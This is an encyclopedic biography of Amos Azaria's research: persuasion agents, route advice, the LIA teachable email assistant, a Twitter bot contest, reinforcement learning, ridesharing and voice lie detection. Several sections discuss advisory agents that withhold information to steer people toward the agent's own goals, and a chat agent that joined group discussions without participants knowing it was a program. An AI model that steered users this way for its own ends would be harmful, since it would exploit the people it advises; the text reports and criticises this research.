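# Amos Azaria: his career from Bar-Ilan and Carnegie Mellon to Ariel University

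## Doctorate at Bar-Ilan University on agents that persuade people

Amos Azaria is an Israeli computer scientist at Ariel University. Most of his work concerns programs that deal with people: programs that advise them, take instruction from them or try to catch them lying. His doctorate was about software that influences what people choose. He went on to build assistants that users can teach in plain language, and since late 2022 he has also studied large language models, the text-generating neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. Azaria (2023), in his *Curriculum Vita (CV)*, lists these degrees and posts:

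- 2002–2003: B.A. in computer science, with outstanding excellence, the Technion, Haifa
- 2010–2014: PhD in computer science, Bar-Ilan University, Ramat Gan
- 2014–2016: postdoctoral researcher, Machine Learning department, Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh
- 2016–2021: senior lecturer in computer science, Ariel University
- 2021 onwards: associate professor in the same department

Azaria's CV has no entry for the years between 2003 and 2010. The doctorate also has two end dates. Bar-Ilan's record of the thesis, *Automated Agents for Human Persuasion* (2015), dates the award of the degree to 27 April 2015, when Azaria was already at Carnegie Mellon, according to his CV.

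Sarit Kraus and Yonatan Aumann supervised Azaria's thesis. Kraus had written a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy for her own doctoral research, and her group at Bar-Ilan built software that bargains and argues with people. In her *Curriculum Vitae*, Kraus lists a 2011 European Research Council grant titled "Computers Arguing with People", and General Motors funding from 2010 to 2017 for work on getting users to accept automated systems. The General Motors funding is relevant because much of Azaria's doctoral work is about drivers. Aumann's joint work with Azaria and Kraus was instead about what reward to offer a person for doing a task.

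### The case for learning how people choose

In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. Human-agent interaction is the study of agents whose success depends on how people respond to them. For example, a navigation system designed to save fuel can't do so if the driver ignores it. The designer of such a system needs a human model, which is a formula or trained predictor of what a person will choose in a given situation.

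Game theorists assume that every player picks whatever serves that player best, and they look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. In a sole-authored two-page outline of the doctorate from 2012, also titled *Automated Agents for Human Persuasion*, Azaria rejected this approach as a guide to how real people behave. People respond to the way a choice is framed, anchor on arbitrary numbers and have trouble with self-control. They often do not play equilibrium strategies, so an agent that plays one may be choosing its best response to behaviour that people do not show. Azaria proposed learning a model of actual behaviour from data and psychological theory, then searching for the action that works out best for the agent if the model is right. He also wanted the model to carry over to new people and new settings.

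*Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes preliminary experiments with an agent that followed its equilibrium strategy in a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. The agent did not compromise, the human negotiators became frustrated, and the talks often ended without agreement. Equilibrium agents also did badly in most of the other negotiation games that Kraus's group studied.

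The results on persuasion are more mixed because of Azaria's own early studies, in which an agent gives a person truthful but possibly partial information to steer a choice. When people chose between roads, an agent with a learned human model scored significantly higher than an equilibrium agent. In a second game, about sandwiches and played for profit, the learned model brought no significant advantage. Kraus guesses that people find it easier to maximise money than a score that stands for time. If so, the premise of the thesis is strongest where the stakes are things like minutes and comfort, which is where Azaria mostly applied it.

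His outline covers advice and rewards as well as disclosure, all in cases where the interests of the agent and the person "differ but do not contrast". His example is a traffic control centre that shares the commuters' aim of a quick journey but would also like to collect more tolls. If the agent and the person wanted exactly the same thing, the agent could reveal everything. If their interests were opposed, the person would most likely ignore the agent's recommendations.

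### The route-advice study

*Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, by Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, develops the idea most fully. It appeared in 2012 at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, and Azaria, Gal and colleagues published an extended journal version under the same title in 2016. Earlier work by Azaria and others had looked at programs that give advice once. Here the program advises the same person repeatedly, so a bad recommendation can weaken its later influence on that person.

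A participant plays a commuter who chooses one of four roads to work each day, after a navigation system recommends one. Travel time and fuel consumption vary with the traffic. The system has both figures for every road, but the driver learns only how the chosen road turned out, after the trip. The driver tries to minimize total travel time over all rounds, while the system is meant to minimize fuel consumption. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.96, so it lasts 25 rounds on average.

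An example with two roads shows the system's problem. All the numbers in it are invented.

| | Highway | Back road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jammed day | 50 minutes, 3 litres | 35 minutes, 2 litres |
| Clear day | 30 minutes, 3 litres | 60 minutes, 2 litres |

Suppose that ten commutes alternate between jammed and clear days. A purely self-serving system recommends the back road every time, and if the driver always obeyed, the ten trips would use 20 litres of fuel. But obeying takes 47.5 minutes on average, against 40 on the highway, so after one day of each kind the driver gives up on the system and takes the highway for the other eight, bringing the total to 28 litres. If the system recommends the back road only on jammed days, the driver averages 32.5 minutes and keeps trusting it, and the total is 25 litres. The self-serving policy uses less fuel than this only if the driver obeys for more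 than five of the ten days. Whether the system should be selfish therefore depends on how quickly people stop following its advice, and predicting that requires a model of human behaviour.

Azaria and his co-authors treated the driver as a gambler in front of several slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem known as the multi-armed bandit. This driver has five machines: the four roads, plus "do what the system recommends". Each option carries a running cost, built up from the driver's own experience, with a default value for rounds in which the driver did not try it. The candidate models differ in how they build the running cost:

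- Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight of a past trip is inversely proportional to its age. A terrible commute has half its initial weight after two rounds and a tenth after ten, so it fades fast at first and slowly later.
- Exponential smoothing mixes the latest cost, in a fixed proportion, with the old running figure. A road that the driver did not take keeps its old figure.
- The short-term memory model averages the last seven rounds, after the psychologists' rule of thumb about how many items people can hold in mind.
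- A baseline averages all past experience with no discount.

A second component predicts people's choices from the running costs. It uses quantal response, a theory from behavioural economics in which people usually take the option whose cost seems lowest but sometimes take a worse one. An option with running cost z gets a weight of e^(−λz), and its probability is its share of all the weights. The parameter λ sets how strongly differences in cost affect the choice. At zero people choose at random, and at high values they nearly always take the option with the lowest cost. The recommended road gets two weights, its own and that of "do what the system recommends", so advice makes a road more likely to be chosen, and more so when following advice has gone well before.

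The team fitted these models to some records of human play and tested them on others. Hyperbolic discounting with quantal response predicted human play best.

Finding the best advice was then a matter of computation, but an exact answer was out of reach, because the calculation has to track continuous traffic figures together with a history of choices that can grow without limit. The researchers tried two shortcuts. One finds the best recommendation for today on the assumption that all later recommendations will be random. The other, which they call the social utility approach, recommends the road with the lowest value of

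(1 − w) × travel time + w × fuel,

with both quantities scaled to be comparable. At w = 1 the system is wholly selfish and at w = 0 it serves only the driver. The designers set w by looking for the value that minimises the system's own expected fuel cost over the whole interaction, given the human model. The driver's time counts only because neglecting it costs fuel later.

Hundreds of people played, and Azaria and colleagues recruited those in the journal study through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 2012 study used two kinds of traffic, one in which a model from transport engineering linked fuel and time and one in which they were independent. The social agent did better than all the alternatives, including the one-step shortcut. The journal version added three simpler rivals: no advice, the advice that is best for the user, and the advice that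 is best for the agent. The social agent beat these too. People followed advice less after earlier advice had turned out badly for them.

The journal version also repeated the test in a second scenario, the climate control of a fictional car. The user wanted both comfort and low power consumption, while the agent's only goal was to save energy. Users could also follow the advice partly, by choosing a setting near the recommended one. The social agent again performed best, which is decent evidence that the method's success was not specific to the road game, though Azaria and his co-authors had to build a new human model for the car scenario.

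### An agent that hunts for a liar

In the route study, the person always knows that the recommendation comes from a system. Azaria, Kraus and Ariella Richardson of the Jerusalem College of Technology dropped that condition in a study of group discussion. They presented the full paper, *An agent for deception detection in discussion based environments*, in 2015 at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. According to the abstract, the agent's task is to find a deceptive participant and alert the others.

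A short version of the work, *An Agent for Deception Detection in Discussion Based Environments* (Azaria, Richardson and Kraus, 2014), gives the design and the main figures. In the game, four players have found a treasure, and one of them is secretly a pirate. They talk by text, using a menu that allows about 4,000 sentences, and then the three honest villagers vote. If a majority names the pirate, the villagers split the money; otherwise the pirate takes it all. In a second version of the game, a pirate who escapes the majority vote keeps the money only if at least one vote went against a particular villager, which gives the pirate a reason to talk. The agent, DIG, plays as a villager. The researchers trained it on earlier games to judge who is honest and to recognise when players fall under suspicion, so that it could avoid suspicion itself.

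The experiments involved 320 people in the United States. Groups without the agent caught the pirate in 27.5% of basic games and 26.5% of games in the second version. When DIG played one of the villagers, the rates rose to 43.7% and 39.7%, both statistically significant increases. Unaided groups did barely better than chance, since three villagers voting at random produce a majority against the pirate 7 times in 27, or 26%.

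It is less clear how much of the gain is persuasion, because DIG has one of the three votes. If the two human villagers still voted at random, DIG could produce the 43.7% without changing anybody's mind by picking the pirate about 73% of the time (calculated from the rules of the game). The catch rates show that the agent helps its group, but one would have to look at the human votes separately to know whether it convinces people.

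### Laboratory games and divided interests

The human models come from people playing a road game for a score, in which losing half an hour did not make anyone late. Real drivers might abandon a bad adviser sooner, or they might keep using a familiar app for years out of habit, and these experiments cannot show which. Azaria and colleagues did find that their approach worked with new people and with choice problems outside the training data, but those problems were still of the same general type. Kraus acknowledges that larger changes are harder. Her group's best negotiating agent, developed on data from Israel and Egypt, took a lot of time and effort to adapt for new experiments. In a 2022 summary, Azaria returned to the general question of how people treat agents.

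An agent that advises people may have interests that differ from theirs. Azaria's 2012 outline compares the agent to an investment consultant with preferences of his own. The consultant may not lie outright, but he may withhold some of what he knows and recommend an investment that is not the best one for the client. Azaria describes this position without defending it. He and his co-authors often motivate the work with benign cases, such as lowering emissions, or a doctor's system that holds back a new antibiotic to slow the spread of drug resistance. Other cases are not obviously benign, such as the toll collector, or a navigation system that picks a route partly to gather data from the driver. Azaria's CV also lists a 2013 paper titled *Movie Recommender System for Profit Maximization*.

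The route study gives a partial answer, that exploiting people is bad strategy because they stop listening. This protects drivers only against losses they can notice. A driver who never learns how long the other roads take will not notice that the recommended one is three minutes slower every day, and a system that optimises w for its own benefit has no reason to recommend a faster one. Kraus addresses the point for a negotiating agent that gained partly at the human partner's expense. She does not count this as a fault, since the aim was to maximise the agent's score, but she adds that future designers may prefer to maximise the welfare of both sides. The pirate study raises a different problem, because the participants did not know that one player was a program and, according to their comments, none suspected it. The 2014 paper reports this but does not discuss whether a real chat room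 should allow it.

### The dissertation award

The thesis won the 2015 Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award from the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), the main professional body for this field. The foundation's page *Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award* lists the thesis with its title slightly rearranged, as "Agents for Automated Human Persuasion", and Piotr Skowron as runner-up. The award goes to dissertations defended that year, which fits the university's date for the doctorate better than the 2014 in the CV. An (2016) announced the result for the committee in March 2016, in *2015 IFAAMAS Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award*, and listed the criteria as originality, depth, impact and written quality, supported by good publications. Azaria was to present the research at the foundation's conference that May, near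 the end of his time at Carnegie Mellon.

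## Carnegie Mellon: assistants that users can teach in plain language

In 2014 Azaria became a postdoctoral researcher in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department, where he began working with Tom Mitchell, a collaboration that later included papers on language models. According to Spice (2018), in *Mitchell Named CMU's Interim Dean of School of Computer Science*, Mitchell had co-founded the research centre that became this department, the first of its kind in the world, in 1997. Mitchell had long been interested in software assistants. In *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant*, Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues (1994) already expected programs for scheduling or managing workflow to need significant customisation.

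After a doctorate on modelling people so that a program could influence them, Azaria worked on how people could change what a program does. *Instructable Intelligent Personal Agent* (Azaria, Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2016) starts from the way people train human assistants. Someone stuck in traffic can tell an assistant to estimate the arrival time by GPS, check who is waiting and email them, and the assistant will know what to do the next time. Siri and its rivals at the time could only carry out commands that their developers had programmed. The three researchers wanted users to be able to add commands that no developer had thought of, by explaining them rather than programming. Users could also teach the assistant their own wording, for example that "drop a note to Bill" means "send an email to Bill".

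### From a sentence to an action

Their system, the Learning by Instruction Agent (LIA), is a text-based email assistant. It has 45 built-in functions, such as sending the current draft and copying a value from one field to another. It also has a store of facts that the user can add to in plain language, for instance by creating a contact named Charlie and giving him an email address.

A semantic parser connects the user's words to these functions by turning each sentence into a command a computer can run. LIA's parser uses combinatory categorial grammar, in which words behave like functions that take neighbouring words as inputs. Its dictionary gives each word a grammatical category and a fragment of program. "Send" has the category S/InstanceName, which means it needs the name of a thing on its right, such as "email", to form a complete command, S. Its program fragment is (lambda x (send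 x)), or "take x and send it". Given "send the email", the parser skips "the", combines the other two words and produces (send email), which LIA runs.

Many sentences have more than one possible parse. "Set", for example, has one dictionary entry for putting literal text into a field and another for copying a value from elsewhere. The parser gives each parse t of a sentence s the score

θᵀφ(t, s)

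and picks the parse with the highest score. Here φ(t, s) is a list of features of the parse, such as which dictionary entries it uses, and θ is a list of weights. The parser learns the weights from examples that pair a command with the correct program. LIA started with about 150 of these examples and a little over 300 dictionary entries.

### Teaching a new command

When LIA can't interpret a sentence, the parser outputs a special function, unknownCommand, which opens a teaching dialogue when run. Users therefore don't have to decide in advance to program anything. LIA offers to learn the command and asks for the first step. The user answers with commands LIA already knows. LIA runs each one immediately, so the user can see whether it works, and asks for the next until the user types "end".

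In one participant's session, an email from Alex about the coming week's work asks the participant to forward it to Charlie, whose address is already in the store of facts. The participant types "forward charlie", which LIA does not understand, and agrees to teach it. The first explanation fills in the recipient, subject and body, but there is no draft to fill in. LIA points this out and asks whether to create one. The participant then gives the full sequence, shown here in simplified notation:

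| Instruction | Stored step | Step after generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| create new email | create a draft | same |
| set recipient list to charlie's email | recipient = address of charlie | recipient = address of x |
| set subject to current email's subject | subject = subject of current email | same |
| set body to current email's body | body = body of current email | same |
| send email | send the draft | same |

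LIA chains the steps into one program, but it can only forward things to Charlie. The next stage, which the researchers call lexicon induction, adds new entries to the parser's dictionary. The algorithm looks for parts of the taught sentence whose meaning also occurs in the program. "Charlie" refers to a contact that occurs in the recipient step, so it could be an input. The algorithm replaces it with a variable x and attaches the resulting template to the remaining word, "forward". If a longer sentence has several possible inputs and several words that could carry the template, the algorithm creates an entry for each combination, leaving out function words. Finally, LIA adds the taught command to its training examples and retrains the parser, which adjusts the weights to favour parses that give the right program. "Forward bob" should then work too, if there is a contact named Bob with an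 address.

The result depends on how the user explains the task. If the participant had typed out Charlie's address instead of writing "charlie's email", the contact would not have appeared in the program. The algorithm would then have found no input to replace, and the new command would presumably have worked only for Charlie.

### The user studies

For the 2016 paper, Azaria and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. After 13 training tasks, each participant had to read 12 emails and do what the senders asked, such as replying, forwarding or passing on a message. None of the tasks required teaching, and participants could quit at any time. Fifty people finished, and all but four of them taught LIA new commands and reused them. Most taught it to reply and to forward. One participant, who kept typing "read" instead of "read email", taught LIA to accept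 the shorter form.

The paper's main figure, a time saving of 39.4%, is an estimate, since the study had no comparison group. The researchers multiplied the number of times people used each taught command by the number of steps in it. This gave about 52 steps per finisher, or some 12 minutes at an average of 14 seconds per command. That is roughly 40% of the 30 minutes or so that finishers took, not counting long pauses. But the natural baseline is the time they would have needed without teaching, about 42 and a half minutes on the same assumptions, which makes the saving only about 28%. Even this may be too high, because the calculation does not subtract the command a user types to start each taught sequence. The researchers left it out, reasoning that people often defined a short command to replace a single complicated one.

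Azaria, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) found in *An agent for learning new natural language commands* that people assigned to LIA completed the task faster than people assigned to an agent that could not learn. This comparison is better evidence that teaching saves time than the 2016 estimate was. The team also published 4,759 commands, each with its program, and tested several kinds of parser on them.

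The dropout rate in the first study is a bigger problem. Many of the 73 people who did not finish left within a few minutes, but 28.5% of all participants quit after spending more time than the fastest finisher needed to finish. LIA failed to interpret 15.4% of the 12,654 commands, and another 5.4% produced an error when it ran them. Among finishers, the rates were 9.9% and 4.9%. The researchers note that people whose commands LIA could not execute were more likely to drop out early, so the time savings come from participants for whom the parser worked relatively well.

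LIA also carried out some commands wrongly without producing an error. Some participants typed "set a as b" to give a the value of b, and LIA did the reverse. The researchers did not count such cases and left the problem for future work.

The results support the claim that users don't need to know how to program. Programming experience correlated only weakly (0.1) with the number of steps people gained from teaching. The six participants who reported no programming knowledge gained 43 steps on average, though this is a small group. Participants who finished mostly felt that LIA understood them (5.5 on a scale of 1 to 7) but were less sure they wanted such an agent on their phone (4.6).

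### Two related systems for smartphones

LIA can only combine functions that its developers built in, but the tasks people do on a phone are spread over many separate apps. *SUGILITE* (Li, Azaria and Myers, 2017) lets the user teach the phone a task by demonstrating it. When SUGILITE cannot execute a spoken command, the user performs the task once in the ordinary Android apps while the system records the steps. It then uses the wording of the command, the recorded steps and the structure of the apps' screens to produce a script that also covers variations of the task. Azaria was the second author of the paper, which received an honourable mention at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The work continued for years without him, and *Demonstration + Natural Language* (Li, Mitchell and Myers) sums up five years of it.

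LIA also couldn't learn conditions. A taught command was a plain sequence of steps, so a user couldn't teach "if it snows and I have a meeting at nine, set the alarm for seven". In *InstructableCrowd*, Huang, Azaria and colleagues (2019) had human workers create these conditional rules. The user describes a problem by voice or text, and the system recruits ten people on Mechanical Turk, at 50 cents each, who ask questions and build IF-THEN rules for the phone. The system uses LIA's framework to recognise the request that starts the process. Azaria was again the second author.

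Huang and colleagues tested the system on twelve people with little or no programming experience, who also made rules by hand in an editor on the phone. Crowd-made rules that the participants had then edited scored 0.93 out of 1 for choosing the right sensors and actions, and rules made by hand scored 0.94. Details such as times and names were correct in 91.3% of cases with the crowd and 96.7% with the editor. Even without the wait for the rule or any editing, talking to the crowd took 3 minutes 45 seconds on average, a minute longer than making a rule by hand. Seven participants preferred the editor and four the crowd. Three of those four described the crowd as quick, although it took them longer. The four had found the editor harder to use than the others had, so conversation may mainly help people who struggle with menus.

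Mitchell also kept working on the problem of conditions. In a later version of LIA, Labutov, Srivastava and Mitchell let users teach it reusable conditional procedures.

Azaria's CV lists two $100,000 grants from Samsung for this research. The first, in 2015, was for "Teaching Mobile Devices New Tasks by Instruction" and was shared with Mitchell. The second, in 2016, was for LIA.

### What large language models change

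Much of LIA's machinery dealt with a problem that is now far smaller. An agent built on a large language model can take a request in free wording, decide on the steps and carry them out with the tools it has. It does not need a hand-built dictionary, and it probably does not need to be taught how to forward an email. Most participants in the 2016 study taught LIA to reply to and forward emails, so much of that teaching would now be unnecessary.

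Users still have to explain their private meanings once, and the assistant has to remember them, because a model can't learn from general text what a particular person means. One participant, for example, taught LIA that "go" means "move to next email and read it". It also remains difficult to notice when a command runs without errors but does something the user did not want. Azaria and colleagues hoped that a community of users would teach one assistant together, but saw that some taught commands would be personal, confusing or even malicious, and that someone would have to decide which ones to share with everybody.

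### The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge

During the same period Azaria took part in a contest closer to his earlier work on deception. For four weeks in February and March 2015, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had six teams search Twitter data for "influence bots", automated accounts that try to shape opinion on a topic. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes the contest and the methods of the three best teams.

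The data came from a real experiment in late 2014, in which teams had used bots against anti-vaccination activists. The contestants received 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets, and had to find the bots that promoted vaccination. There were 39, but the teams did not know the number. They submitted guesses to a server, which told them immediately whether each one was right. The score was

correct guesses − 0.25 × wrong guesses + days left when the team had found every bot.

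Azaria was on the team from Sentimetrix, a company co-founded by Subrahmanian; the paper lists his affiliation as Carnegie Mellon and Sentimetrix. The team found all 39 bots by day 16 of 28, with one wrong guess. It won with 50.75 points, made up of 39 for the bots and a speed bonus of 12, minus 0.25 for the wrong guess. This confirms his CV's description of him as a "member of winning team", although the paper does not separate his contribution from his colleagues'. The University of Southern California came second with 45 points. It made no wrong guesses but took six more days, so it would have won by a quarter of a point without the speed bonus.

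Sentimetrix found its first four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand. It found 25 more by looking for accounts similar or connected to the known bots, then trained a classifier on the results to find the last ten. The team also tracked changes of opinion over time, which exposed bots that posted anti-vaccination tweets to get into that community and later switched sides.

Some conditions made the task easier. A server confirmed each guess, which investigators on a live platform would not have, and the bots came in two types, built by two teams, so finding one bot made it easier to find the next. Subrahmanian and colleagues do not claim that the process can run without people. Every detection team relied on human judgement, and the three best teams found that machine learning alone was not enough because there was too little training data.

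## Ariel University: his post, students and research areas

Azaria has worked at Ariel University since 2016, and his CV of 23 February 2023 lists him as an associate professor. By then he had supervised ten finished theses, eight for a master's degree and two for a doctorate. He was then supervising eight students, six of them doctoral. Noam Hazon, a colleague in the department, co-supervised a third of these projects.

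In 2019, Azaria and two colleagues received 4.7 million shekels from Israel's Council for Higher Education for a computing cluster, the largest grant on his CV. He has also shared five grants from the Ministry of Science, which total about 3.2 million shekels. The largest of the five is for studying life in the Babylonian exile. The others are for work on shared rides, self-driving vehicles, particle accelerators and explanations for recommendation systems.

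### A position paper on how people treat agents

Much of the work at Ariel still concerns programs that interact with people. *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* (2022) sets out Azaria's view of what such programs get wrong. He wrote the paper alone for the early career track of IJCAI, a large AI conference, and it contains no new experiment.

He claims that people are not rational in the game theorist's sense, but that they do pursue goals and change their behaviour once they see how an agent acts. If a self-driving car stops on a highway whenever it predicts that a pedestrian wants to cross, people may start crossing highways, and children may step up to the road just to make the car stop. The car's predictions then fail because they were based on people who had never encountered such a car.

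Azaria criticises three common ways of building agents:

- Some designers assume that the person wants exactly what the agent wants, or exactly the opposite. Azaria thinks almost no real interaction fits either assumption. Even two people at a board game usually both want to enjoy it.
- Others learn a fixed model of human behaviour from data and then optimise against it. The agent tends to expect better results than it gets, because people do not stay as the model describes them.
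- Others let the agent learn by trial and error which actions pay off, with the person as just another part of the environment. This could in theory capture how people adapt, but it takes so much interaction that designers usually run it in simulation.

The criticism of fixed models applies to some of his own doctoral work, including a 2012 paper about setting rewards for human workers, which he cites as an example of the approach.

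He proposes seven alternatives. The simplest is an agent that, like a train, never adapts, so people can predict it and learn to keep out of its way. Azaria rejects this for cars, because a car must not hit someone who makes a mistake. Another is to retrain the model of human behavior on people who have already dealt with the agent, and to repeat this as the agent changes. An agent could also alternate between pursuing its own goal and the person's, provided it can signal whose turn it is.

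The proposal with the most evidence behind it is the one he calls social optimization. The agent maximises

βu(A) + (1 − β)u(H),

where u(A) is the agent's own benefit, u(H) is the human's, and β is between 0 and 1. This is the same idea as the weighted sum of fuel and travel time in his route-advice study. Azaria's argument for it is that the human model will be wrong, and probably wrong in a particular direction, since people will depart from it in ways that benefit themselves. An agent that already gives weight to their benefit is better prepared for that. He wants β to be higher when the model is accurate and lower when the two sides' interests largely coincide. (In the passage on taking turns he describes a β near 1 as altruistic, which contradicts the formula.)

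He cites the route-advice study and a 2022 paper with his student Ido Shapira, *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, as evidence. Shapira and Azaria found that an agent trained on a model of people built from limited data did not perform well in practice, so they proposed the weighted sum instead, with a formula for the weight. Azaria gives reasons but no results for most of his other proposals. The route study partly supports the claim that people adapt, because drivers followed advice less after it had worked out badly for them, but the highway case is a thought experiment.

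An agent that weighs people's goals also has to know what they are. Azaria criticises existing models for relying only on behaviour, and he doubts that an agent can work out people's goals from that alone. If asked directly, people may not know their goals or may misreport them to get better treatment. He favours using surveys and having agents ask people why they did something.

### Reinforcement learning: telling an agent when to pay attention

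In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. It estimates the total future reward for each action it can take in each situation, or state, and corrects that estimate based on what happens next. The designer chooses how many steps, n, the agent waits before making the correction. If n is small, the correction relies heavily on the agent's estimate for a nearby state, which may itself be wrong, while a large n includes many later rewards, which vary with chance and with the agent's later choices. The standard algorithms use one value of n everywhere.

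In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2018) let n vary from state to state, with help from a human. They compare this to a driving lesson. A teacher who sees an obstacle ahead may say "watch out" without saying whether to brake or turn. If the car then hits the obstacle, the student knows which moment to think back to.

The criticality of a state is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how much the choice of action there affects the total reward. Spielberg and Azaria treat it as proportional to the variance in reward across the available actions, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. If every action leads to the same result, the criticality is 0. Their algorithm, CVS, adds up the criticality of the states the agent passes through and corrects the earlier estimate once the sum reaches 1. The agent therefore looks far ahead when its choices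 matter little, but only as far as the next important decision.

Their own example is a chain of four states, S0 to S3, in which the agent has a choice only in S3. S3 has criticality 1 and the others 0. To add some numbers, suppose that the right action in S3 earns 10 points, that the agent happens to pick it on the first attempt, that all estimates start at zero, and that each correction fully replaces the old value. After each run through the chain, the best estimates for the four states are:

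| Run | One-step learning (S0, S1, S2, S3) | CVS (S0, S1, S2, S3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 3 | 0, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 4 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |

One-step learning passes new information back by one state per run. CVS corrects all three earlier states directly from S3, so it needs two runs instead of four, and the difference grows with the length of the chain.

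An agent could also wait until the end of each run to learn from it, which is called Monte Carlo learning. But then a good early choice is rated poorly because of a bad later one. Spielberg and Azaria built a test in which the best route runs through a junction with many bad exits and a single good one. The Monte Carlo agent mostly avoided that junction after poor early results. The CVS agent kept returning to it, first took the best route after about 60 runs, and mostly stayed with it.

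In a simpler road network, Q-learning, the ordinary one-step method, needed about 7,000 runs to settle on the best route, while CVS found it almost at once. In a shooting game where nothing the player does after firing matters, Q-learning took about 1,400 games to reach an average score of zero, and CVS took about 100. In a tennis game, with a neural network making the estimates, CVS matched the computer opponent about twice as fast as the standard method did.

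These tests suit the method well. The road networks consist of long stretches without choices, and in all three environments a simple rule gives the criticality, such as 1 when the tennis ball is coming towards the agent and 0 when it is moving away. The competing algorithms did not have this information. Spielberg and Azaria also left out an obvious comparison with an algorithm that uses a fixed n of, say, five or ten, although they argue that a fixed n is the problem.

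They acknowledge that the definition makes a straight, empty road critical, even though it seems uncritical, because a driver who suddenly turns the wheel may hit a wall. They suggest giving more weight to plausible actions. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines criticality more loosely, as the variability of the expected reward across actions, and does not assume that the agent acts optimally afterwards. It also treats criticality as a person's estimate, so two teachers may rate the same state differently. Spielberg and Azaria also applied the idea to AI safety in a 2022 paper listed on Azaria's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

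### Shared rides: passengers' satisfaction as the goal

When ridesharing operators decide who travels together, they usually try to minimise distance or fleet size, or to maximise profit, and treat passengers' comfort as a constraint. In *Human Satisfaction as the Ultimate Goal in Ridesharing*, Levinger, Azaria and Hazon (2018) made passengers' satisfaction the objective. They studied the case where everybody starts from the same place, such as an airport, and each car holds four passengers.

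To learn what people like, they recruited 414 participants through Mechanical Turk. Each rated imaginary trips from 1 to 7, once as a private ride and once as a cheaper shared ride that took at least as long. The descriptions also gave the number of other passengers and the participant's seat. Two trips were checks, in which the shared ride cost more than the private one. The researchers removed 131 people who preferred the shared ride even then, and 26 who would not give personal details. The remaining 257 gave 1,028 pairs of ratings, averaging 5.01 for private rides and 4.41 for shared ones.

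The team trained a neural network on these answers to predict how much more or less satisfied a passenger would be than on a private ride. Its root-mean-square error on new data was 1.75 points, almost three times the average difference in satisfaction between the two kinds of ride. On the data used to choose between models, the network had an error of 1.70 and plain linear regression 1.73, so the extra complexity improved accuracy very little. Errors of this size matter less for an average over many passengers than for any one of them, provided they aren't all in the same direction.

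The fares come from a separate formula, which values a minute of a passenger's time at 30 cents and gives everyone in a car the same gain over travelling alone. Suppose one passenger lives 10 minutes away and another 20, a minute of driving costs a dollar, and a car that serves both needs 25 minutes. The fares are then $8.25 and $16.75, instead of the $10 and $20 they would pay alone. The second passenger saves $3.25 but loses five minutes, worth $1.50, and gains $1.75, the same as the first.

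The assignment algorithm, Simsat, puts the passengers in random order and places each one in the car where that adds most to total predicted satisfaction, or in a new car if joining any existing one would lower the total. It repeats this with new random orders, about 100 times for ten passengers, and keeps the best result. Levinger and colleagues tested it with groups of six to ten passengers, on random networks and on a map of Toulouse. They compared it with programs that search every possible grouping but optimise something simpler, such as cost alone or the gain in the fare formula. The program that minimised travel time gave every passenger a private car. Simsat came close to the best achievable satisfaction, much closer than the exhaustive programs did.

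Levinger and colleagues conclude that a richer model of satisfaction matters more than a better search. They also used the learned model to judge the results, which makes this conclusion less surprising, since a program that optimises for a given score will usually beat one that optimises for something else. No one took the rides to test whether the score was accurate. Azaria's 2022 criticism of fixed human models applies to his own study, which optimises against a model of people who had only read about the rides. The researchers did plan a game that would simulate a ride and let the model learn from repeated play.

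### Detecting lies from the voice

The pirate-hunting agent from Azaria's doctoral years worked with text. At Ariel, he and his students moved on to speech, with a $200,000 grant shared equally with a partner in Taiwan. In *Multilingual Deception Detection by Autonomous Agents* (2020), Neiterman, Bitan and Azaria developed a game to collect spoken statements in English and Hebrew. The game lets researchers know which statements are false, which is rarely possible with recordings from ordinary life.

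In *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, Chen, Levitan and colleagues note that people rarely do better than chance at spotting lies. Neiterman and colleagues trained one model to detect lies and another to predict which statements listeners would think were lies. These can differ, since listeners may disbelieve a nervous speaker who is telling the truth.

Spielberg and Azaria had left the human trainer out of their experiments, but the speech project tested its agent against people. Shapira and Azaria had stressed how hard it is to model people from little data, and a game that produces labelled statements is one way to collect more. In *An agent for competing with humans in a deceptive game*, Mansbach, Neiterman and Azaria (2021) built a program that plays a card game against people and judges from the voice whether the opponent's claim is true. It won significantly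 more games than a simple agent without the deception model. The model was also more accurate than human listeners, although that is a modest achievement if people are close to guessing.

The number of wins is a clearer measure of the agent's success than the catch rate in the pirate study. But it is weak evidence about lies outside the game, because a player who bluffs is following the rules and risks only a lost round. Someone who lies to the police or an employer may sound quite different. Merav Chkroun and Azaria took up a related subject in *Autonomous Agents for Interrogation* (2024).

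### What the breadth of topics gained and cost

dblp also lists papers from the Ariel years on keyboard layouts, ovulation detection, racing cars, small drones, the way porous materials hold water, and a function connected with Goldbach's conjecture in number theory. One gain is visible in the grants and co-authors. Azaria could work with specialists in other fields, and the projects on vehicles and on Babylonia brought in money that a narrower programme on human-agent interaction might not have attracted. His students also got subjects of their own. The first authors of the criticality, ridesharing and card-game papers all wrote theses on the same subjects.

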